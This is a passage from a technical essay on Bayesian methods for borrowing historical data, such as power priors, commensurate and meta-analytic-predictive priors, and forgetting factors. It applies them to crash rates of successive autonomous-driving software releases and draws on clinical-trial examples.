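The approximation is slightly rough at these counts. Using B's exact Poisson likelihood moves the estimate of 1.10 to 1.07.

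Suppose the regulator again wants the top of the interval to be below 1.25. With $\sigma = 0.2$, B passes after 8 crashes but fails after 16. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it passes in both cases, though only narrowly after 16 crashes.

This prior treats B as equally likely to be better or worse than A. A team with good reason to expect an improvement of about 10% could centre the prior on $\log\lambda_A - 0.1$ instead. The team's expectation would then lower B's estimated crash rate, so a regulator would want to see the reason for it.

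### The discount weight that matches a given spread

In the calculation above, A's weight of 19.0 is the borrowed crash count: B's estimate is as precise as if 19 of A's crashes had been B's own. A power prior with weight $a_0$ borrows $a_0x_0$ crashes. Setting the two equal gives

$$a_0x_0 = \frac{1}{1/x_0 + \sigma^2} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + x_0\sigma^2}$$

For 80 old crashes and a spread of 0.2, $a_0$ is $1/(1 + 3.2) = 0.24$. Anyone who prefers the power prior can use this formula to turn an opinion about how much crash rates change between releases into a discount weight. Conversely, a conventional weight of 0.5 applied to A's 80 crashes implies a spread of about 0.11, which is a strong assumption to make by default.

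Clinical statisticians similarly measure historical information in numbers of patients. *Adaptive adjustment of the randomization ratio* uses a commensurate prior to compute an "effective historical sample size" for a trial. The trial assigns more new patients to the experimental drug when the old and new controls show no strong sign of differing.

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved a closely related result with an extra factor of two. In their model, the old and new studies both vary around a common mean, each with standard deviation $\tau$. For normal data and a flat prior on the common mean, they showed that the power prior gives the same posterior as this model only at one particular weight. They extended the result to a wide class of models, including the Poisson, as an approximation for large samples. For crash counts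 the weight is

$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + 2x_0\tau^2}$$

The factor of 2 appears because A and B depart independently from the common mean, so the variance of the gap between them is $2\tau^2$. Since $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap, $\sigma^2 = 2\tau^2$ and the two formulas agree. The distinction matters when an analyst takes a spread from a meta-analysis, which normally reports $\tau$. Entering $\tau = 0.2$ as if it were $\sigma$ gives A's record a weight of 0.24 instead of the correct 0.14.

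### A ceiling on what A can contribute

As A's record grows, the term $1/x_0$ shrinks towards zero and the borrowed crash count approaches $1/\sigma^2$, but it can't exceed that number.

| $\sigma$ | Equivalent $a_0$ for 80 old crashes | Crashes borrowed | Most that any record could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 19 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 4 |

Once A's crash rate is well known, the remaining uncertainty about B's rate comes from not knowing how much the two rates differ, and B's own miles can reduce that uncertainty.

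A fixed $a_0$ does not cap the borrowed crash count the way a fixed $\sigma$ does. Suppose A had 800 crashes in a billion miles, while B still had 16 in 10 million. With $a_0$ fixed at 0.24, the borrowed crash count rises from 19 to 190 and B's estimated rate falls from 1.10 to 0.84, almost A's rate. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.2, the borrowed crash count rises only to 24 and the estimate falls to 1.05. Chen and Ibrahim point out that the matching weight shrinks as the old data set grows, and consider this desirable because old data should not dominate the result just because there is a lot of it.

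The ceiling limits how much borrowing can reduce test driving. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 125 million miles for estimating an injury rate to within 20% corresponds to about 96 injuries. With a spread of 0.2, A can supply at most 25 of them, so B would have to drive about 92 million miles. With a spread of 0.5, B would need about 120 million. With a spread of 0.1, a long enough record for A would meet the target before B had driven at all, and an assessor who finds that unacceptable should also reject a spread of 0.1.

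The conversion also gives different weights to different kinds of crash. If A had 3 fatal crashes, a spread of 0.2 implies a weight of about 0.89 for them, against 0.24 for the 80 injury crashes. Three crashes are too few for the approximation to be accurate, but the fatal crashes would still get much more weight. Chance alone makes A's fatal crash rate so uncertain that a typical change between releases adds little uncertainty. Using the same spread for both assumes that fatal and injury crash rates vary equally from release to release, and there are too few fatal crashes to check this.

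### Separate spreads for separate behaviours

A release rarely affects all types of crash equally, so in the earlier left-turn example, an analyst might allow a spread of 0.5 for left-turn crashes and 0.1 for the rest. The formula then borrows 3.3 of the 20 left-turn crashes and 37.5 of the other 60.

A power prior can also easily discount each crash type by a different amount if the types are counted separately. This is harder in a regression model, where one likelihood contains the effects of rain, darkness and road type. Murray, Hobbs and Carlin (2015), in *Combining nonexchangeable functional or survival data sources in oncology*, object that a power prior then generally has only one weight for all of these effects. In the commensurate version that Chen and colleagues describe, each coefficient has its own spread. A fleet that replaced the software for detecting pedestrians in the dark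 could keep most of what A's record shows about rain and discount what it shows about darkness. The fleet would, however, have more spreads to choose or estimate.

### Letting the data choose between a small and a large spread

If the spread $\sigma$ is fixed, the amount borrowed from A stays the same however much the two releases' crash rates differ. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the calculation borrows 19 crashes from A whether B has had 8, 16 or 60. The methods Hobbs and his co-workers developed therefore treat $\sigma$ as unknown and update it with the data.

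These papers usually describe the spread by its precision, $1/\sigma^2$. For crash counts, the precision equals the maximum number of borrowed crashes, which makes the papers' priors easy to interpret. For example, a precision of 200 allows up to 200 borrowed crashes.

A prior on the precision can look vague and still be quite informative. According to *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025), the original method used a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, for the logarithm of the precision, with centre 0 and scale 30. This puts half the probability on ceilings below one crash and about 44% on ceilings above 200, leaving only about 6% for the range in between, where most changes between driving releases would presumably fall.

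Murray and colleagues describe a spike-and-slab prior in which the precision takes one large value (the spike) with probability $p_0$, making the two rates practically equal. Otherwise, the precision comes from a range of small values (the slab), and the rates may be very different. The software package *hdbayes* (2025) has a default spike close to a precision of 200, or a spread of 0.07. Van Rosmalen and colleagues used the same spike with a slab of precisions from almost zero to 2, which corresponds to spreads of 0.71 or more.

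With those settings and $p_0 = 0.5$, 8 crashes for B in the running example raise the probability of the spike from 50% to 75%, and 16 crashes lower it to 20%. This is a clearer response than the normalised power prior gave to the same counts. After 16 crashes, the estimate for B is about 1.4 crashes per million miles, but it would be about 1.1 if the analyst had started with $p_0 = 0.9$. Murray and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to $p_0$ and recommend choosing it by simulation, so that the errors are acceptable over a range of plausible true differences.

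The gap between the spike and the slab is a worse problem for driving. Say A had 800 crashes in a billion miles and B has had 104 in 100 million, a rate 30% higher. That is a lot of evidence about a moderate rise, yet the analysis with $p_0 = 0.5$ stays about evenly split between a spread of 0.07 and spreads above 0.7, neither of which describes that rise. *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing* (2026) avoids the gap by mixing two half-normal distributions for $\sigma$ itself, with scales of 0.25 and 2.0, so a spread of 0.2 or 0.3 is well within the first.

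### The cancer trials and the simulations

The motivating examples come from colorectal cancer, where Murray and colleagues describe two consecutive trials. In the first, a drug combination called IFL delayed the disease longer than two alternatives and became the standard treatment. The second trial gave its control group the same IFL regimen and compared it with two new combinations. IFL patients did similarly well in both trials, slightly better in the second, so the first trial's IFL patients look like a reasonable source of extra controls.

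Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues introduced the commensurate prior in 2011, in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information*, and tried it on a colon cancer trial. Borrowing made the observed reduction in tumour size statistically significant, which is both the method's appeal and the reason to check how often it produces significance when there is no effect. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin extended the method to regression models in 2012, in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, and applied it to the time before colon cancer progressed. They warn that assuming the old and new populations are identical can have "drastic consequences" for error rates and power when the old data are biased.

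Van Rosmalen and colleagues measured those consequences in simulated survival data. Each data set had three old trials and one new one, with 150 patients per treatment group, and the new drug either did nothing or reduced the death rate by 30%. The control groups' log death rates varied around a common mean with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4. The false-positive rate is how often the analysis found an effect when the drug did nothing, with a target of 5%. Power is how often it detected the drug that worked. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate and then the power, each estimated from 500 simulated data sets.

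| Standard deviation between trials | New trial only | Fixed spread of 0.1 (Pocock) | Spike-and-slab commensurate prior | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6%, 66% | 4.0%, 85% | 4.4%, 86% | 5.2%, 88% |
| 0.1 | 4.2%, 69% | 6.8%, 84% | 8.6%, 83% | 9.6%, 84% |
| 0.2 | 4.0%, 67% | 15.2%, 75% | 14.4%, 73% | 25.4%, 73% |
| 0.4 | 4.8%, 67% | 42.8%, 66% | 17.2%, 67% | 54.2%, 65% |

When the trials were alike, the commensurate prior gained nearly as much power as pooling, with no drawback. When they differed greatly, it did far less harm than pooling or a fixed spread. It did less well in between. At a standard deviation of 0.2, it raised power by only 6 percentage points and more than tripled the false positives, and its estimates were no more accurate than those from the new trial alone. The gap in its prior is a likely cause, since typical differences between these trials were about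 0.3. Van Rosmalen and colleagues call the borrowing "overenthusiastic" and suggest that other settings might do better.

All the methods were roughly unbiased on average in these scenarios, because the old controls were as likely to do better than the new ones as worse. But errors that cancel out over many trials don't cancel out for someone running a single trial or approving a single release. With a steady improvement of 5% per trial, most of the borrowing methods, including this one, became biased even on average. The commensurate prior's false-positive rate rose from 8.6% to 13.8%, and adjusting for the trend brought it down to 6.2%. Software developers aim for steady improvement, so a fleet's analyst should expect a trend of some kind.

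### Why two releases reveal so little about the spread

As with the discount weight, A and B supply only one difference from which to estimate $\sigma$. After 16 crashes for B, the best-fitting spread is about 0.64. But the data are only 2.4 times less likely under a spread of 0.2, and only 1.9 times less likely under a spread of 2, which would make a fiftyfold change in the crash rate unremarkable. After 8 crashes, the best-fitting spread is zero, and the data are only 1.14 times less likely under a spread of 0.2.

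More driving would do little to improve the estimate of $\sigma$. If both releases had driven so far that we knew B's rate to be exactly double A's, a 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ would still run from about 0.3 to 22. By then the choice of $\sigma$ would hardly matter, because B's own record would settle its crash rate. The choice matters most in B's first weeks, when the data provide the least information about it.

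The same difficulty arises with real trials. Van Rosmalen and colleagues also analysed three leukaemia trials with about a thousand deaths in total, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation around a common mean ran from 0.01 to 0.65. If that interval applied to crash counts, a new release could borrow up to about 2,500 crashes at the lower end and up to about one crash at the upper end.

In their version of Pocock's method, van Rosmalen and colleagues fixed the spread at 0.1 and repeated the analysis with 0.05 and 0.2. For release B, which had 16 crashes, spreads of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give estimated rates of 0.91, 0.96 and 1.10 crashes per million miles, all well below its recorded rate of 1.6.

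## What can several earlier releases together say about the next one?

A single earlier release gives only one comparison with B, which is too little to show how much crash rates normally change between releases. A fleet with a longer history provides more comparisons. Suppose release A were three releases that drove in the same cities under the same reporting rules and together had the same 80 injury crashes in 100 million miles.

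| Release | Injury crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| A2 | 24 | 30 | 0.80 |
| A3 | 26 | 40 | 0.65 |

A meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior uses the variation among past rates to predict the next one. Meta-analysis is the standard way of combining several studies of the same question. Neuenschwander and colleagues set out the MAP method in their 2010 paper *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials*.

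### Predicting B from three old rates

The model gives every release its own true crash rate and treats the logarithms of those rates as draws from one normal distribution:

$$\log\lambda_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\ \tau^2), \qquad j = \text{A1, A2, A3, B}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical log crash rate and $\tau$ is how far releases usually fall from it. This is the same $\tau$ as in Chen and Ibrahim's model, so the between-release spread $\sigma$, which measures how far two releases usually differ, is $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. The analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ from the old releases and predicts B as the next draw.

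Using one distribution for all four releases assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any crashes, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one release than from another. Swapping the releases' names would not change the analyst's expectations. Exchangeable releases can still have different rates, as long as the differences follow no known pattern. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) calls the biases that such a model allows for "non-systematic". *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing the old trials' patients and other medication before relying on this assumption.

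The three observed rates would differ somewhat by chance even if the releases were equally safe, so the analyst has to separate chance from real variation. Let $x_j$ be a release's crash count, $y_j$ its observed log rate and $\bar y$ the average of the log rates, weighted by crashes. Then

$$Q = \sum_j x_j\,(y_j - \bar y)^2 = 2.59$$

Chance alone would produce an average $Q$ of about 2, one less than the number of releases. A standard estimator converts the excess into a variance:

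$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q - 2}{\sum x_j - \sum x_j^2 / \sum x_j} = \frac{0.59}{53.1} \approx 0.011$$

This makes $\tau$ about 0.11 and $\sigma$ about 0.15. The estimate of $\mu$ corresponds to 0.81 crashes per million miles and has a variance of 0.016. B's log rate is uncertain both because $\mu$ is uncertain and because B will differ from the average, so the two variances add up to about 0.0274. One over that variance is the borrowed crash count, about 36 of the 80 crashes. B's predicted rate is between 0.59 and 1.12 crashes per million miles with 95% probability.

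If $\tau$ were 0.11, these three releases could never provide evidence equivalent to more than about 67 crashes, however far they had driven. An unlimited number of releases would raise that limit only to 89.

Once B has driven, the analyst multiplies this prior by B's likelihood. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, note that this gives the same result as analysing the old and new data together in one model. The two-step version is useful for a safety decision because the operator can publish the prior before B has driven.

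### Three releases barely determine the spread

The figure of 36 assumes that $\tau$ is known, but $\tau$ is very uncertain. If all three releases were equally safe, chance would still produce a $Q$ of 2.59 or more about 27% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ runs from 0 to about 1.3. All 80 crashes count in full if $\tau$ is 0, but together they count for less than one crash if it is 1.3.

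A Bayesian analysis therefore gives $\tau$ its own prior and averages over the values that remain plausible. This prior is usually a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, whose scale sets how large $\tau$ is likely to be. In the table, the borrowed crash count is again one over the variance of B's predicted log rate.

| Assumption about $\tau$ | 95% range for B's rate | Crashes borrowed |
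|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0.65 to 1.01 | 80 |
| Exactly 0.11 | 0.59 to 1.12 | 36 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.59 to 1.12 | 39 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.35 to 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.24 to 2.7 | 3 |

The same three releases supply 39 crashes' worth of evidence or 3, depending on a number the analyst chose beforehand for the prior. Weber and colleagues call the choice of this prior crucial when there are fewer than five trials.

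A scale of 1 is common in medicine. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, use it for rates of heart attacks and similar events per patient-year, the closest medical equivalent of crashes per mile. But they have 64 historical trials, enough for the data to correct a poor prior. A worked example in the software package *bayprior* (2026) uses the same scale with only three trials, and the resulting prior puts the control patients' response rate anywhere from 18% to 45%. The package also reports the full posterior distribution of $\tau$, so a reviewer can check how much variation the analysis assumed.

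For driving software, a scale of 1 seems much too large. It gives even odds that $\tau$ exceeds 0.67, where a difference of one standard deviation between two releases is a factor of about 2.6. Few engineers would expect that from a monthly update to the same cars. A scale of 0.1 is more plausible, but then most of the case for borrowing 39 crashes comes from the prior, not the fleet's record. Longer mileage for A1, A2 and A3 would hardly help. The operator needs more releases, or evidence from other fleets about how much releases tend to vary.

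### Allowing for the chance that the past is irrelevant

B might also contain a fault unlike anything in the earlier releases. Schmidli and colleagues' robust MAP prior allows for this by mixing the MAP prior with a vague one:

$$p(\lambda_B) = w\,p_{\text{MAP}}(\lambda_B) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{vague}}(\lambda_B)$$

The mixture weight $w$ is the probability, before B drives, that the earlier releases are a good guide to B. (Some papers use $w$ for the weight on the vague part instead.) After $x$ crashes, Bayes' theorem changes the weight to

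$$w' = \frac{w\,m_{\text{MAP}}(x)}{w\,m_{\text{MAP}}(x) + (1-w)\,m_{\text{vague}}(x)}$$

where $m_{\text{MAP}}(x)$ and $m_{\text{vague}}(x)$ are the probabilities that the two priors gave to B's crash count before B drove. The weight moves towards whichever prior made the better prediction.

For B, the version with 36 borrowed crashes can be approximated by a gamma distribution equivalent to 36 crashes in 45 million miles. The vague part is a gamma distribution with the same mean, 0.80 crashes per million miles, but equivalent to only one crash. The probability of 8 crashes in B's first 10 million miles is 0.126 under the MAP part and 0.043 under the vague part, so the weight on the MAP part rises from $w = 0.5$ to 0.74. For 16 crashes, the probabilities are 0.0075 and 0.0169, and the weight falls to 0.31. The estimate is then the weighted average of the two parts' estimates, $0.31 \times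 0.95 + 0.69 \times 1.51 = 1.34$ crashes per million miles.

That is a reasonable response to a doubled crash rate, but it depends on the starting weight and the amount of information in the vague part, both of which the next table varies.

| Vague part is worth | Starting weight $w$ | Weight after 8 crashes | Weight after 16 crashes | Estimate after 16 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crash | 0.5 | 74% | 31% | 1.34 |
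| 1 crash | 0.8 | 92% | 64% | 1.15 |
| 0.1 crash | 0.5 | 93% | 62% | 1.19 |
| 0.1 crash | 0.8 | 98% | 87% | 1.03 |
| 0.01 crash | 0.5 | 99% | 93% | 0.99 |

Making the vague part vaguer increases borrowing from the old releases, even though it looks cautious. As with very small discount weights, the vague part becomes so wide that it gives almost no probability to 16 crashes, so the MAP part predicts that count better even when its own prediction is poor. This is Lindley's paradox. To avoid it, Schmidli and colleagues proposed a vague part worth one observation, which is why the vague part here is worth one crash.

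*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studied these settings together and found that the centre of the vague part matters too. One set-up compares a single group of patients with a fixed threshold, much as a regulator would compare B with a crash-rate limit. Centring the vague part on the threshold, as a sceptic might, produced fewer false positives than centring it on the old data. In the running example, moving the centre from 0.80 to a limit of 1.25 raises the estimate after 16 crashes from 1.34 to 1.41.

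They also warn that the posterior can have two peaks, which they interpret as a sign of unresolved prior-data conflict. B's posterior after 16 crashes, in the first row of the table, has a sharp peak near 0.93 crashes per million miles and a broad, low one near 1.4. Reporting only the mean of 1.34 would hide the two competing explanations for B's crashes, bad luck and a worse release.

### Choosing the weight by asking about crashes

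A safety team would struggle to say whether $w$ should be 0.5 or 0.8, and the table shows that neither number means much until someone has chosen the vague part. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, suggest that clinicians instead name the result at which they would be evenly split on whether the old data are relevant. The statistician then calculates $w$ from that result.

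For B, the team could set the starting weight $w$ by judging how many crashes in 10 million miles would leave it evenly split on whether A's record applies. With a vague part worth one crash, $w = 0.5$ implies an answer of 14 crashes and $w = 0.8$ about 17. A team that answers 12, which is 50% more than A's record suggests, needs a starting weight of 0.35. If B then has 16 crashes, the weight falls to 19% and the estimate is 1.40. If the team keeps its answer of 12, making the vague part ten times weaker hardly matters, because the starting weight drops to 0.11 and the final weight is 17%.

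Ratta and colleagues tested matched settings like these in a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and a prior worth 100 more controls. When the old and new controls agreed, borrowing raised the power from 60% to 80%. Within the range of disagreement they considered plausible, the false-positive rate reached about 17% at worst, against a target of 5%. Both figures were nearly the same whether the vague part was worth one patient or a sixty-fourth of a patient. The weaker vague part did much better only when the old and new controls differed by 50 standard deviations, where its false-positive rate was 6% instead of 99%. A fleet will never see a difference that extreme, so the question about crashes is the more useful part of their work.

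Other methods set the weight from the new data. Chen and colleagues describe the self-adapting mixture prior, in which the analyst specifies the smallest difference that would matter and a likelihood ratio from the new results determines $w$. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* lists versions that use tail probabilities or predictive p-values instead. These methods spare the team a hard judgement, but the prior then depends on B's crashes, so the operator cannot publish it in advance.

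### Two medical examples

Schmidli and colleagues illustrated the robust MAP prior with a phase II proof-of-concept trial, an early test of whether a drug works, using control patients from four earlier studies. They particularly recommend the method for adaptive designs, where researchers can assign more of the remaining patients to the control group if the new controls' results differ from those of the old controls partway through.

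Weber and colleagues give the full numbers for another early trial, which tested the drug secukinumab against a placebo in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had included 513 placebo patients, of whom 127 improved. The MAP prior reduced these to the equivalent of 43 patients, 11 of them improving, so each old patient counted for about a twelfth of a new one. Borrowing this data let the researchers give the drug to four patients for every one on placebo. In the final comparison, 15 of 24 patients improved on the drug and 1 of 6 on placebo. The trial met its criterion for success, which was a probability of at least 95% that the drug's response rate was higher than the placebo's.

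The drug would have passed without any borrowing, because the probability is still 97% with uniform priors for both groups. Borrowing did make it possible to plan a trial with only six placebo patients.

### The order of the releases

The main objection to using a MAP prior for software is that the calculation doesn't depend on the order of the releases. The three example rates fall steadily, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.65, but the prediction for B would still be 0.81 if they had risen from 0.65 to 1.00. An engineer would expect a rate below 0.81 in the first case and above it in the second, and underestimating a rising crash rate is the more dangerous mistake.

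Trends cause problems in medicine too, as van Rosmalen and colleagues' simulations of steady improvement showed. Leaving out the oldest trials is an obvious remedy, but it lets researchers who already know the results pick the trials that suit them. Chiam, König and Posch (2026) simulated such selection in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* and found that it can bias even an analysis with a robust MAP prior. They point out that researchers often have a respectable reason for leaving a trial out, such as its age.

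A fleet operator could easily do the same by dropping A1 as out of date. The predicted rate for B would fall from 0.81 to about 0.72. The remaining two releases are similar enough that the estimate of $\tau$ would drop to zero, and the borrowed crash count would rise from 36 to 50. Removing the worst release would therefore make the prior both more favourable and more precise. An operator should set the rule for including releases before anyone compares their crash rates.

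A more open way to deal with a trend is to put it in the model. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* describes the extension, which replaces the common mean $\mu$ with a regression on known features of each trial. For releases, the simplest feature is the release number:

$$\log\lambda_j \sim \text{Normal}(\alpha + \beta j,\ \tau^2)$$

Fitting this model to the three releases with $\tau = 0$ gives a fall of 19% per release and a predicted rate of 0.52 for B. If the rates had risen instead, the prediction would be 1.24. The model now responds to the order of the releases, but the data hardly support a trend. The 95% interval for the change per release runs from a 38% fall to a 5% rise, and three exchangeable releases would be in falling order one time in six.

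The trend term also adds uncertainty to the prediction. The analyst has to estimate a slope as well as an average and then extend the line beyond the last data point, where an error in the slope affects the prediction most.

| Model for the three releases | Crashes borrowed, $\tau = 0$ | Crashes borrowed, $\tau = 0.11$ |
|---|---|---|
| No trend | 80 | 36 |
| Trend | 11 | 8 |

Even these figures make the trend model look better than it is. Fitting the line uses two of the three data points, leaving only one to estimate how far releases scatter around it. Röver and Friede (2022), in *Using the bayesmeta R package for Bayesian random-effects meta-regression*, warn that such regressions often overfit because they include few studies, and that they have little power to detect a real effect.

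Holzhauer and Weber describe a more modest alternative that adds a single term for a systematic difference between all the old studies and all the new ones. The term's prior has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, implying about a 25% chance of a more than twofold difference in either direction. They applied it to trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, where control patients had 0.009 cardiovascular events per patient-year in the older trials and 0.013 in the newer ones. With the extra term, the analysis relied less on the older, lower rate, though the conclusion about the drug hardly changed. They report that this approach does better than the robust MAP prior when the old and new data conflict moderately. For a fleet, it would allow B to differ from earlier releases without assuming that an old trend continues.

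Estimating a trend loses less information when the history is longer. With ten releases of about 27 crashes each and $\tau$ still at 0.11, the model would borrow about 62 crashes without a trend and about 30 with one, a loss of roughly half, compared with more than three quarters for the shorter history. But a straight line through ten releases assumes that developers keep improving the software at the same pace. Models in which the rate drifts from release to release drop that assumption. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) tested one on simulated trials and found that allowing for larger drifts kept false positives under control but limited how much the analysis could borrow.

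## Should the discount grow with the number of releases elapsed?

A MAP prior makes the same prediction regardless of the order of the earlier releases. Most engineers would trust last month's release more than one from two years ago, because every update in between moved the software further from the old version. Two simple rules account for this by lowering A's discount weight with each new release.

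### The geometric rule and the drift rule

The geometric rule multiplies the weight by a fixed factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, at each release. After $k$ releases, A's weight is

$$a_0 = \delta^k$$

The drift rule starts from the crash rate. It assumes that the log crash rate takes a random step up or down at each release, with a standard deviation equal to the between-release spread $\sigma$. The variances of independent steps add up, so after $k$ releases the difference from A has variance $k\sigma^2$. Using that variance in the earlier conversion from spread to weight gives

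$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + k\,x_0\,\sigma^2}$$

where $x_0$ is A's crash count. This formula holds if the releases in between add no data of their own. The table applies both rules to A's 80 crashes.

| Releases since A | Weight, geometric rule ($\delta = 0.8$) | Crashes borrowed | Weight, drift rule ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Crashes borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 64 | 0.56 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 26 | 0.20 | 16 |
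| 10 | 0.11 | 8.6 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 4.7 |

The two rules give A the same weight after ten releases, but they reduce it at different rates. The drift rule removes almost half of A's weight at the first release, because 80 crashes determine A's rate precisely enough that even one random step adds a lot of uncertainty. After that it discounts more and more slowly. The geometric rule removes a fifth of the remaining weight at each release, so little is left after 20 releases.

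The two rules differ more when the crash count changes. If A had 800 crashes in a billion miles, after ten releases the geometric rule would borrow 86 of them and the drift rule only 9.9. With 3 fatal crashes, the geometric rule would again give a weight of 0.11, while the drift rule would give about 0.77. The drift rule is more sensible in both cases, because its fixed spread limits how much a large record can contribute and discounts a sparse one only lightly.

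Both rules give predictions that depend on the order of the releases. Crash rates for A1, A2 and A3 fell from 1.00 to 0.65 per million miles. The geometric rule gives these releases weights of 0.51, 0.64 and 0.80 and predicts a rate of 0.77 for B. If the order of the three records were reversed, it would predict 0.83. The drift rule, which works forward one release at a time, predicts 0.77 for the original order and 0.85 for the reverse. The MAP prior gave 0.81 for both orders.

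### Forgetting in time-series forecasting

Forecasters used the geometric rule long before anyone proposed power priors for clinical trials. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2008) traces it to work by Smith in 1979. The forecaster raises the current posterior to the power $\delta$ and uses the result as the prior for the next period. Repeating this raises the likelihood from $k$ periods ago to the power $\delta^k$, so the method is a power prior whose weights depend only on the age of the data.

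For a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$, the new shape is $\delta\alpha + (1 - \delta)$ and the new rate is $\delta\beta$. The extra $1 - \delta$ is equivalent to less than one crash and keeps the distribution's peak in place. The forecaster's best guess therefore stays the same while the uncertainty grows, which is why Triantafyllopoulos describes the method as implicitly assuming a kind of random walk.

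Other fields call $\delta$ a forgetting factor. *Dynamic dependence networks* (2016), on financial forecasting, applies one to the probabilities of competing models, so a model that did well long ago loses its lead unless it keeps doing well. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) describes separate factors for different parts of a model, such as trend and season. An analysis of fleet data could similarly discount left-turn crashes faster than other crashes if developers often rewrite the left-turn code. Setting $\delta = 1$ would mean that nothing ever changes, which the 2018 paper calls "obviously desirable but rarely practically relevant".

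The usual way to choose $\delta$ is to find the value that would have forecast past data best. For the three example releases, a $\delta$ of about 0.5 best predicts A2 from A1 and then A3 from both. But it gives the observed counts only about 1.2 times the probability that $\delta = 1$ does, so three releases can't settle the choice. *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (2017) gives the forgetting factor its own prior at every step, so that the model can forget quickly after an abrupt change and slowly otherwise. That suits a data stream with many observations per step, but a release with 8 crashes provides very little information about its own forgetting factor.

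### The memory limit

Under the geometric rule, the miles that count towards a safety claim can't grow forever. Suppose every release drives $m$ million miles. After $n$ releases, the total credit, including the current release's own miles at full weight, is

$$m\,(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^{n-1}) = m\,\frac{1 - \delta^n}{1 - \delta} < \frac{m}{1 - \delta}$$

At 10 million miles per release and $\delta = 0.8$, the discounted total approaches 50 million miles, of which at most 40 million are borrowed from earlier releases. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) uses the same result in an optimisation algorithm, where discounting by $\beta$ keeps past information at the equivalent of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ observations. A factor of 0.8 gives four observations, which here correspond to four releases' worth of miles.

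At $\delta = 0.8$, the fleet reaches 45 million miles of credit after ten releases, and another hundred releases would add only 5 million. Reaching Kalra and Paddock's 125 million miles for estimating an injury rate would require a $\delta$ above 0.92. Reaching their 275 million miles without a death would require either a $\delta$ above 0.96 or, at $\delta = 0.8$, more than 55 million miles per release. The hundred-car fleet in their example, with a new release every six weeks, would never have more than 12.5 million miles of credit at $\delta = 0.8$.

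The drift rule also has a memory limit. If each release adds 8 crashes and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the total settles at about 33 crashes' worth of information, 25 of them borrowed. At that point each new release discounts the accumulated record by the same factor, 0.75, so the drift rule has turned into a geometric rule. In general, when every release adds $x$ crashes, the two rules match in the long run if

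$$\sigma = \frac{1 - \delta}{\sqrt{\delta x}}$$

We can use this formula to see what a given $\delta$ implies about the software. For 8 injury crashes per release, $\delta = 0.8$ implies a spread of 0.08, which is believable for monthly updates. At the human rate, there would be only about 0.11 deaths per release, and the same $\delta$ then implies a spread of about 0.7, as if the death rate typically doubled or halved with each update. The approximation is poor for such small counts, but it still clearly shows that using one $\delta$ for every kind of crash discounts evidence about rare crashes too quickly.

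Forgetting also doesn't remove the effect of a steady trend. With $\delta = 0.8$ and equal mileage in each release, the borrowed miles are on average five releases old. If the crash rate rises by 5% at every release, the estimate from the borrowed miles is 20% too low for the current release. If the rate falls by 5% each time, the estimate is 33% too high, which is a safer error.

### Older control patients in platform trials

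Ageing data is a problem in medical platform trials, which test several drugs against a shared control group and let drugs enter and leave over time. When a drug enters late, the control patients enrolled before then are called non-concurrent controls, because they could not have been assigned to that drug. They usually received the same control treatment at the same hospitals as later control patients. But patients and general care may have changed since, and that change can look like an effect of the drug.

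Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, reviewed 43 papers on methods for using non-concurrent or external controls. In 34 of them the method gave the older data less weight, and in 11 it used a regression model. Only two covered count data, such as crash counts.

The Bayesian Time Machine, which Saville and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides a trial into intervals of equal length and assumes that neighbouring intervals have similar control results. According to *NCC* (2023), which describes a software package for these analyses, the method uses a second-order model, which can follow a trend as well as a drifting level. The drift rule corresponds to the simpler first-order version. *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* uses a first-order model, with one step between consecutive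 interim analyses.

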